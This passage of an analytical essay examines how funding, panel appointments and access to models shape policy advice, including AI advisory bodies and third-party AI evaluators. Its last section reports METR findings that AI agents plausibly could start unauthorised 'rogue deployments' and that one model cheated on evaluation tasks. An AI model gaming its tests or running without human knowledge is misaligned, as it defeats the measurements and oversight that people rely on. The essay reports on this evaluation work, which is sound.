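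The evidence on what the non-profits said is weaker. The researchers scored how similar comments were in wording, and found that a recent grant made the donor's and grantee's comments 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar than usual for that pair. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The researchers also measured how negative each comment was, to check that grantees weren't using the donor's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no sign of that, but they also found no sign that the pair's comments became closer in tone after a grant.

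Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may sell their comments, or companies may give money to groups that already agree with them on a coming rule, and the money lets those groups comment. The second explanation is a selection effect, but it would still involve companies timing their donations very precisely.

One of Bertrand and colleagues' examples could fit either explanation. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works to improve poorer families' access to housing and credit. The next year both commented on a proposed rule that would make lenders keep some of the risk of the mortgages they issued. Both asked for wider exemptions, arguing that requiring large down payments would shut people out of home ownership. The institute had its own reasons to think so, and the researchers do not accuse it of deception.

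In other cases, funders seem to have bought support. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, an association of children's dentists stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began calling the evidence unclear, though only the timing connects this change to the gift. The NAACP's Florida branch, which had received $225,000 from an electricity company, filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. The organisation's director later admitted it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities.

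A sincere non-profit can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know who funds it. When a company and one of its recent grantees both commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often in these cases. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbyists did not change these results. One plausible reason is that officials give a company's argument more weight when a group with no obvious stake repeats it. The company may also have worked harder to influence those rules in ways the researchers could not see.

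Think tanks may be less responsive to grants than the average non-profit. Research and policy groups commented more often than other non-profits, but a grant had less effect on whether they commented, although this difference is only marginally significant. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that only about 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated.

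### Sponsored research

Medical researchers have a much larger record to study, because most clinical trial reports state who paid. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

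Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked. If half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, though only six papers had looked at this.

Lundh and colleagues found that the standard checks for bias in a trial's methods could not explain the difference, so a reviewer who went through the sponsored trials one by one might have found little wrong with them. The difference has several possible causes. A company can choose a favorable question by comparing its drug with a weak rival. It can also pay only for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias in the trials.

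The pattern may persist. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably high partly because successful trials attract more citations. The comparison also includes no trials without industry money.

Think tanks rarely run trials. They more often interpret published studies, as scientists do in review articles, and those reviews also tend to favor their funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers with soft drink industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity, and that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to connect second-hand smoke with lung cancer. This is strong evidence that sponsorship and conclusions are correlated, but it doesn't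 show whether the funding changed reviewers' minds or the industry picked reviewers who already held those views.

Policy advice has fewer protections against funder bias than medical research does. A report on how to regulate AI often lacks the protocol and measured outcome that let others check whether a clinical trial's conclusion follows. Its writers therefore have more room to favor a funder, and any bias is harder to detect.

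### Who pays American think tanks

The Quincy Institute added up what three kinds of donor gave to 50 leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023. The totals are minimums, because the institute used the low end whenever a think tank disclosed only a range.

| Source | Total | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $1.49 billion | RAND ($1.4 billion) |
| Foreign governments | $110 million | Atlantic Council ($20.8 million), Brookings Institution ($17.1 million), German Marshall Fund ($16.1 million) |
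| Large defence contractors | $34.7 million | Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), Center for a New American Security ($6.6 million), Center for Strategic and International Studies ($4.1 million) |

Most of the money in the first row went to RAND. The Quincy Institute treats RAND as a special case because it works directly for the US government and runs several government-funded research centres. Without RAND, the US government's contribution falls to roughly $90 million, which is less than foreign governments gave. Among those, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Qatar gave the most.

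RAND accepts neither donations nor project money from firms whose main business is supplying equipment to the Defense Department. This protects its advice on weapons from the companies that sell them, but not from the department itself, which is both RAND's main funder in these figures and a client for its work. In this respect RAND is closer to AISI than to a think tank with dozens of donors. But the figures show only that RAND depends on the department, and the Quincy Institute says that none of its data imply causation.

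Eighteen of the 50 think tanks disclosed almost nothing about their donors, so the true totals are probably higher. The Quincy Institute rated all 50 for transparency and gave itself four stars out of five. It campaigns against what it sees as an overly militarised foreign policy, and chose to track the donors most relevant to that, leaving out foundations, individual donors and most private companies. These are the sources people argue about in AI policy, so the database reveals little about whether philanthropists or technology companies dominate the field.

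### Money on both sides of the AI debate

Among philanthropic funders, much of the suspicion falls on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Center for AI Safety has relied heavily on its funding. The center exists to warn about AI and would presumably do so whoever paid, so the money most likely let more people hear its warnings. That is a selection effect, like the extra reports in the ten-think-tank example.

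Its grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank that works on technology policy, are a more interesting case because the funder and recipient are less obvious allies. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reported two grants totalling $976,000. Lucas was mainly concerned about left-leaning money, not exaggerated risk. Two conservative foundations each gave the think tank more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024.

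Zach Graves, the think tank's president, replied that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue and that its work helps funders shape their thinking about AI, "not the other way around". A 10% limit weakens any one funder's influence but may not remove it, since Egeland and Pelopidas point out that even a fairly small donation can determine whether a report gets written or a colleague keeps a job. Lucas documents a tie between the think tank and its funders but identifies no position that the think tank changed after receiving the grants.

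The best-documented example involving companies concerns researchers' jobs and businesses rather than grants. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms that regulation might affect. The seventeen later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

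Casper and colleagues call this a red flag, and compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They are right that readers should have known about the ties. But the seventeen also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to request. There is also no evidence that the five held different views before they had a stake in the industry, so the ties don't show that their conclusions changed. Someone may doubt the dangers of AI because they own part of an AI company, or may have founded the company because they already doubted the dangers.

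Some philanthropic funders also have a financial stake in AI companies. According to Lucas, the Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay, announced in 2024 that it had bought about 50,000 shares in Anthropic, and the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth. Both have also funded the Collective Intelligence Project, one of three groups that give Anthropic feedback on how its Claude models handle elections. If Claude does well, the group's donors may profit. Lucas does not show that this has affected the feedback.

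The Omidyar Network also helped pay for a study that criticised Anthropic by name. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) faulted the company for concentrating on the inner workings of its models while it was documenting real misuse of them. Anyone predicting the study's conclusions from the funder's shareholdings alone would have been wrong. However, the study does not prove independence from the funder, because the Omidyar Network may well want criticism of AI companies, including those it has invested in. Predicting how a grant might influence research requires knowing what the funder wants to hear, and its investments are only a rough guide to that.

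### Company influence on AI research

Think tanks that take no company money still rely on published research, much of which AI companies produce or pay for. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Using keyword searches, they found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems with AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine and finance.

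Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research on such problems could expose a company to lawsuits or hurt sales. But the figure for the universities was only 6%, and the gap would probably be wider if company incentives were the main cause. Part of the explanation may be that companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, so academics can't easily study these problems.

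The commercial explanation better fits bias and ethics, which only the academics now study. The companies have increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Both are central interests of people who worry about catastrophic risk, so company money seems to favour research on some dangers over others, rather than steering research away from danger altogether. The study measured the choice of topics and did not test whether anyone altered a finding.

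Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined how technology companies can also influence research findings, mostly using examples from social media. Companies can decide which internal results to publish, which outsiders get data, and how strict a statistical test to apply. Meta's own researchers accepted results as significant at the 10% level when they reported that the company's products improved well-being. In a later collaboration, academics and Meta staff studied what happened when people stopped using one of its platforms before the 2020 US election. They estimated a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015 (the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none). Because they had tested many outcomes, they applied a correction that raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported that the effect was not significant, although it would have been at the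 10% level used in the well-being study.

The correction is good practice for a study with many outcomes, so using it does not show that Meta steered the result. The looser standard in the well-being study is harder to defend. Either way, a threshold that few readers would have noticed determined whether they learned that a Meta product had an effect.

Disclosure in the field is also patchy. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The first number counts people and the second counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. The researchers also found papers whose authors did not disclose company money, and others whose authors disclosed it but declared no competing interests. They attribute this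 to lax norms rather than deceit, and guess that many academics see their company ties as irrelevant to their choices.

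## How the choice of members shapes a panel's advice

A minister who convenes an expert panel can get agreeable advice by choosing who sits on it, without the continuing payments a funder would have to make. The members may reach the conclusion the minister hoped for without ever hearing from the minister. This selection effect becomes audience capture only if members also shift their views to suit the people who appointed them, or who might appoint or hire them next.

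Critics of a panel may claim that a member has a tie to an interested party, that the member broke a rule about such ties, or that the tie changed the panel's conclusions. The last claim is by far the hardest to prove, as it is with intelligence estimates.

### Settling the answer in advance

Suppose a government asks a panel of ten whether to restrict a class of AI models, and that 70% of security researchers and 30% of technology executives favour restrictions. A panel of eight researchers and two executives will have on average 6.2 members in favour. With two researchers and eight executives, the average is 3.8. Changing the mix reverses the likely majority, even if every member is qualified and sincere. The appointer can do this without knowing any member's views, by knowing what people in each profession usually think.

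Eligibility rules can favor some interests over others before anyone selects a panel's members. In 2010 President Obama barred federally registered lobbyists from federal boards and commissions, then scaled back the ban after a group of lobbyists sued, according to a CNBC investigation republished by Newsio (2022). Such a ban excludes registered lobbyists for charities as well as companies, but admits a chief executive who has never registered as a lobbyist.

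The chair often has more influence than any other member. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report to survey the evidence. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) points out that the report's chair had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. Whoever picks such a chair also indirectly picks many of the people who write the text.

An appointer can dismiss an inconvenient panel. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. PharmaVoice reports that he had earlier attacked the "weak enforcement" of conflict-of-interest rules, and that some estimates of conflicts in the health agencies may have been overblown. Even a sincere complaint about conflicts can give an appointer a respectable reason to replace people who disagree.

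An official can also choose not to consult a panel. About half of the drugs that US regulators considered in 2010 went before an advisory committee, but by 2021 only 6% did, according to research by Joseph Daval described in AJMC, a health-care journal. Nobody has established why the share fell. The regulators still usually followed the committees' advice when they sought it, so the decision whether to convene one mattered.

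### The pull of the next appointment

Members who hope for another term have a reason to seem sound to the people who could reappoint them, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation applies to them too. One appointment also helps an expert get others. Kahl notes that when Britain named the chair of the AI safety report, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board as a credential. An expert's appointments may reflect independent judgements of merit, or later appointers may be relying on earlier ones, and Kahl observes that outsiders can't tell which. If appointers do rely on each other, an expert who offends one of them risks losing more than one seat.

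Sean Tunis, a physician who has worked for both the US drug regulator and the Medicare health programme, said at the meeting AJMC covered that experts would speak privately about weak evidence for some drugs, but almost none would say so at a microphone. He did not explain what they feared, which could have been losing future appointments, company money or colleagues' goodwill. Whatever the reason, a government that reads only the public record of such a meeting will think the experts more confident than they are.

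### Ties and votes on drug committees

AI panels seldom publish individual votes, so the best measurements come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. Members report their financial interests and vote on the record, so researchers can compare the two. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared them for 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

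The table gives her main results. The sponsor is the company that wants the drug approved. The last column converts the odds into percentages for an imaginary question on which members without ties split evenly.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
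| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

If ties made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for sponsor-only members about 3% of the time, and one as large as the advisory-board gap about 0.5% of the time. Chance could easily produce the result for members tied to both sides.

In *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016), Pham-Kanter found that members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favor. Members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to do so than members with no ties. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between ties and votes, but Pham-Kanter had far more data and separated members tied only to the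 sponsor from those also tied to its competitors.

The evidence that exclusive ties matter more is weaker than the summary suggests. The estimates for sponsor-only members and for members tied to both sides are close enough that, on a rough calculation from the published figures, chance could easily explain the gap. The advisory-board result is much larger and harder to dismiss. It still makes sense that exclusive ties would matter more, because someone who consults for one company has only that client to please, while someone who consults for three rivals will disappoint at least one of them whichever way the vote goes.

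Companies tend to invite scientists who already like their products onto their advisory boards, so the ties may not have changed anyone's vote. A seat on the sponsor's advisory board still predicts a favourable vote, and an official choosing a committee can use that. AJMC quotes Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, warning against both dismissing conflicts and getting "criminally outraged" merely because a tie exists.

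### What exclusion costs

Excluding everyone with industry ties would tend to exclude skilled experts, because companies hire experts for much the same reasons that governments do. In a study for the FDA, the consultancy Eastern Research Group found that committee members with more expertise were more likely to have needed waivers for financial conflicts. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that members with industry ties published more and won more public research grants. Their statistical model, which separates a member's skill from bias, links ties to both greater skill and more votes for approval. They estimate that removing the ties would change votes only slightly.

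Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied committees after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts. Average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval rose, which nobody had intended. They also found that the link between ties and votes depends on which ties researchers count. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one.

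In a small field, excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave almost nobody to give advice. Econlib, a free-market site that opposes such restrictions, reports that when the FDA excluded everyone with a conflict from advising on infantile spasms, a rare and severe form of epilepsy, only one committee member remained available.

Exclusion can also miss ties that pass through other organisations. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who rarely take company money themselves but often help run advocacy groups that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of the committee meetings it studied from 2013 to 2022 included a representative active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug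 under review. The study did not measure whether these representatives voted differently. The disclosure form may be part of the problem, since the section covering such ties takes up about 2% of the space and is headed "Other Involvements". *FDA Advisory Committees*, published in March 2026 by the US government's audit office, the GAO, called for more transparency about how the FDA decides what counts as a conflict.

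Governments that want advice on AI face a harder version of the same trade-off, because much of the knowledge of how the most advanced models work is inside a few companies. A panel without anyone from those companies may misunderstand the technology. The FDA already uses one compromise, in which company representatives sit on committees and supply background but have no vote.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

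In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend ways to advance AI for national security. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who soon became the commission's chair. The commission closed in October 2021.

Schmidt's financial ties to the industry are well documented. Five months after the appointment, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in freight logistics. CNBC found that Schmidt and connected entities made more than 50 investments in AI companies during the commission's life. Winters (2022), a campaigning lawyer, adds in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. Senator Warren's office (2022) cited reports that Schmidt and business partners had put more than $2 billion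 into AI companies.

The commission's advice was good for that industry. It called for the government to double its spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission also drafted what Schmidt described as "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", and Congress adopted some sections word for word.

Nobody has shown that Schmidt broke a rule. CNBC found no indication that he had, and his spokesperson told the broadcaster that he had complied with all rules. People close to Schmidt said the investments were in a confidential filing to the government. Winters, whose organisation had to sue to make the commission open its meetings and records, reports that the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's disclosure. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the Defense Department whether it had given Schmidt any waivers, and whether it had told him to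 sell the Beacon stake or recuse himself. Under the rules she cites, committee members must stand aside from "particular matters" that affect their finances. Such rules suit a decision about one contract better than advice to double a whole field's budget, because a chair who invests in that field can't easily stand aside from such advice. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called Schmidt's investments "technically legal" but wrong.

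It is doubtful that Schmidt's investments changed the commission's advice. Congress had asked how to advance AI, and more funding was a natural recommendation. The other members included senior executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, so replacing Schmidt alone would probably have changed little. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who runs a watchdog group, argued that a technology billionaire will always recommend more money for his own investments, but a sincere believer in the technology would also recommend more money for it. The commission's warnings about China are harder to explain by Schmidt's investments. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that he was building business connections with that industry while issuing the warnings.

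The mandate and the membership seem to have shaped the advice more than any one investment did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had urged the commission to call for binding limits on the use of AI. Winters, who worked there, complains that the final report mentioned privacy and accountability but made no specific proposals to Congress to protect people from harm. A panel with more civil-rights lawyers and fewer executives might have made such proposals, even if its members were no more honest.

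Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, paid for by a Schmidt family fund. The commission's executive director became the project's chief executive, and more than a dozen staff followed. The commission's vice chair and Thornberry, who had by then left Congress, joined the project's board of advisers. Planning must have begun while the commission was still at work, so some staff may have known that their chair would soon be able to offer them jobs. But the commission had published its final report in March, seven months before the announcement, and there is no evidence that anyone shaped the report with a job in mind.

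### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises the US president across the sciences. Donald Trump appointed its first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). FASEB, a federation of biology societies, published the full list of 13. The roles below come from AIP, a federation of physics societies, and the news sites FedScoop and ExecutiveGov.

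| Member | Role | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | Search and AI models |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive, Oracle | Software and cloud computing |
| Michael Dell | Founder and chief executive, Dell | Computers and servers |
| Jacob DeWitte | Co-founder and chief executive, Oklo | Nuclear reactors |
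| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase | Cryptocurrency |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Oracle | Software and cloud computing |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board | Investment |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive, Nvidia | AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Quantum computing |
| Bob Mumgaard | Co-founder and chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion power |
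| Lisa Su | Chair and chief executive, AMD | AI chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive, Meta | Social media and AI models |

At least eight of the 13 members of President Trump's science council lead, founded or help run firms that build AI models, supply the chips, servers or computing power for them, or invest in AI companies. None works mainly on AI safety. AIP calls the membership "a striking departure" from the councils of the previous decades. By contrast, two-thirds of President Biden's 30 advisers belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, according to *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026). The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance.

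These members know a great deal about how companies build and sell AI, and several are direct competitors. On a question about one company's chip, their rivalry might keep any one interest from dominating, like the ties to several firms on the drug committees. That rivalry offers much less protection on whether AI in general needs restraint, because most of the members would lose from tighter limits.

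In October 2026 the council reportedly received a request for a study of AI risk. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter the same month. Readers will learn little from the study if it is reassuring, because the council's membership already made that answer likely. They would learn more from a call for limits on the members' own products. A reassuring study could still be correct, and it wouldn't show that any member had changed their mind to please Trump.

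### The UN panel

The United Nations chose its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI more openly. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 seats. The selectors looked for expertise, a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and members from both developing and developed countries. No more than two members may share a nationality. The selectors also gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Secretary-General then sent the General Assembly a list of exactly 40 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

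These rules make it hard for one country or company to pack the panel, but they don't guarantee a balance of opinion about risk. With about 65 applicants for every seat, the UN could have met every published criterion, including geographic and gender balance, with 40 people who expect AI to be catastrophic or with 40 who think the danger is exaggerated. There is no sign that it did either.

The UN gave up some of the usual ways to influence a panel. The 40 members elected their own co-chairs in March, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN also says nobody at the organisation reviews or approves the findings.

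When governments negotiated the panel's founding, they disagreed about who else might influence it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance. Governments also resisted giving the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

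Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. Checking before appointment is better than checking afterwards, when removing someone is embarrassing for everyone. But the founding resolution did not set out how the panel would make its rules of procedure, whereas governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy of the UN's climate panel. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel's preliminary report had not settled how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Their complaint is about a lack of assurance, so they could be right even if every member is impartial.

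### Overlapping roles in Britain

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The British government chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report, and in July 2025 it named him to the advisory board of the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that funds alignment research. He also sits on a European Union scientific panel and advises Canada's AI safety institute.

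Two organisations that Bengio founded received British public money while he held these posts. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, a research institute in Quebec, without a competitive tender. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair, since the report needed writers and researchers who answered to him and Mila could employ them. The Alignment Project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio leads the funded research. That is about 2.6% of the £27 million the programme had raised by February 2026. The grant covers staff costs and overheads and does not go to Bengio personally.

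As with Schmidt, the ties are clear and nobody has shown a breach. When the government announced LawZero's project, it said Bengio had founded the organisation. Officials completed a conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, as the law requires, but did not agree to publish it. In October 2026 a peer asked the government about the Alignment Project, including which interests its advisory board's members had declared and whether any had recused themselves. The government replied that the board plays no part in choosing which projects to fund, but did not answer the questions about interests and recusals. Kahl points out that a board can still help a member's organisation by shaping a programme's priorities before anyone applies. It isn't known whether this board did, because the programme published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board.

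There is also no evidence that the money changed Bengio's conclusions. He was publicly warning about AI in 2023, before the government appointed him to chair the report. But someone who leads research on AI safety has an interest in governments taking the danger seriously, just as an investor in AI has an interest in governments spending on it. Their personal stakes differ in size, since Schmidt could profit from investments while Bengio's grant supports a non-profit. But a non-profit's founder also wants it to survive, so if Schmidt's stake counts as a conflict of interest, Bengio's should too.

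Kahl's main concern is that each British decision may have been proper while nobody examined how they fitted together. A procurement official checks a contract, and a grant panel checks applications. Kahl proposes a modest remedy in which each institution considers an expert's other posts where they affect the job it is offering.

The second British case involves Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described as a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep his ARIA post. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".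 She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

Onwurah did not allege that Clifford had broken a rule or made a decision that favoured the company. There is also no public evidence that Clifford expected the job while advising the prime minister, so the job is not a reason to reject his earlier advice. An effect on current advisers is harder to rule out, because when an AI company hires a former government adviser, others in similar posts learn that such jobs exist and may be slower to recommend something that would anger a future employer.

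Onwurah also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage. Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA considers a grant that might benefit Anthropic, but so much of the agency's research now involves AI that a chair who always did this might miss a large part of the job.

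## Evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

A company can have power over an adviser it neither appoints nor pays. Third-party evaluators who want to test AI models before release need access that only the developer can give. Official testers have the same problem when they rely on voluntary agreements.

### How access becomes leverage

The company decides how long the tests last and how much access the evaluator gets. An evaluator will learn less from a few days with the finished product than from several weeks with a version whose safeguards are off, along with the model's written reasoning and the company's records of past incidents. Much of this material is secret, so the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement that gives the company a say in what the evaluator can publish. After the evaluation, the company can decline to take part in another.

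METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, found that METR seemed to have had no special access since then. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also has a gap from March 2023 to August 2024. The companies evidently could do without METR, though there is no evidence that they were punishing it for its findings. METR carried out 12 of the 15 evaluations on the list in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

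The risk of losing access can lead an evaluator to soften a report even if it wants only to inform the public. Suppose each assessment is worth 100 points to the public, and one minor criticism would add three points to the current one. If publishing the criticism makes the company five percentage points more likely to refuse the next assessment, the expected loss is five points, so the evaluator should leave it out. A discovery worth 40 points is still worth publishing. An evaluator that reasons this way will drop small criticisms and keep large ones, if it can tell them apart. But many small omissions can add up to a flattering picture of a company.

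METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this pressure. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR took no payment, but it admits in a footnote that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

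A careful evaluator might cut such claims anyway. Cutting them would bias the report only if equally weak but flattering claims stayed in, and METR doesn't discuss those. METR stands by its conclusions, including the worrying finding that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. METR made a more serious concession by letting any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw where the assessment was heading.

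### What the agreements allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the company to those grounds. Anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The restrictions loosen once the model is public, when it is too late for the findings to affect the decision to release it.

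METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under similar terms in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed these terms and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review.

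METR reported catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had tried on the same setup. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and it came to about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so it depended on the company for some of its evidence as well as for access.

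METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to detect open cheating would probably detect worse tendencies too. The argument is sensible, and METR said it would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved. It is also a charitable reading of a bad result, and outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been as charitable to a company it didn't depend on for access.

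METR obtained better terms elsewhere in 2026:

| Arrangement | What the company could block | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Its own non-public information; it could also leave unannounced | That a company had made redactions, which METR did when it thought them highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had this power |
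| Assessment at Anthropic, October | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended heavily on them |

Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason to remove it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic could influence which one METR chose, and outsiders can't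 redo the analysis without the redacted evidence.

Closer access may still be worth this risk. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that tests of finished models could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Intelligence analysts face the same trade-off when they decide how closely to work with policymakers.

### Payment and staff

METR and Apollo have made opposite choices about funding. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and it has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. By its August 2026 funding update, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It could therefore keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill, but it would still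 need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. METR's donors are also an audience, and those who give because they fear losing control of AI may prefer alarming results to dull ones.

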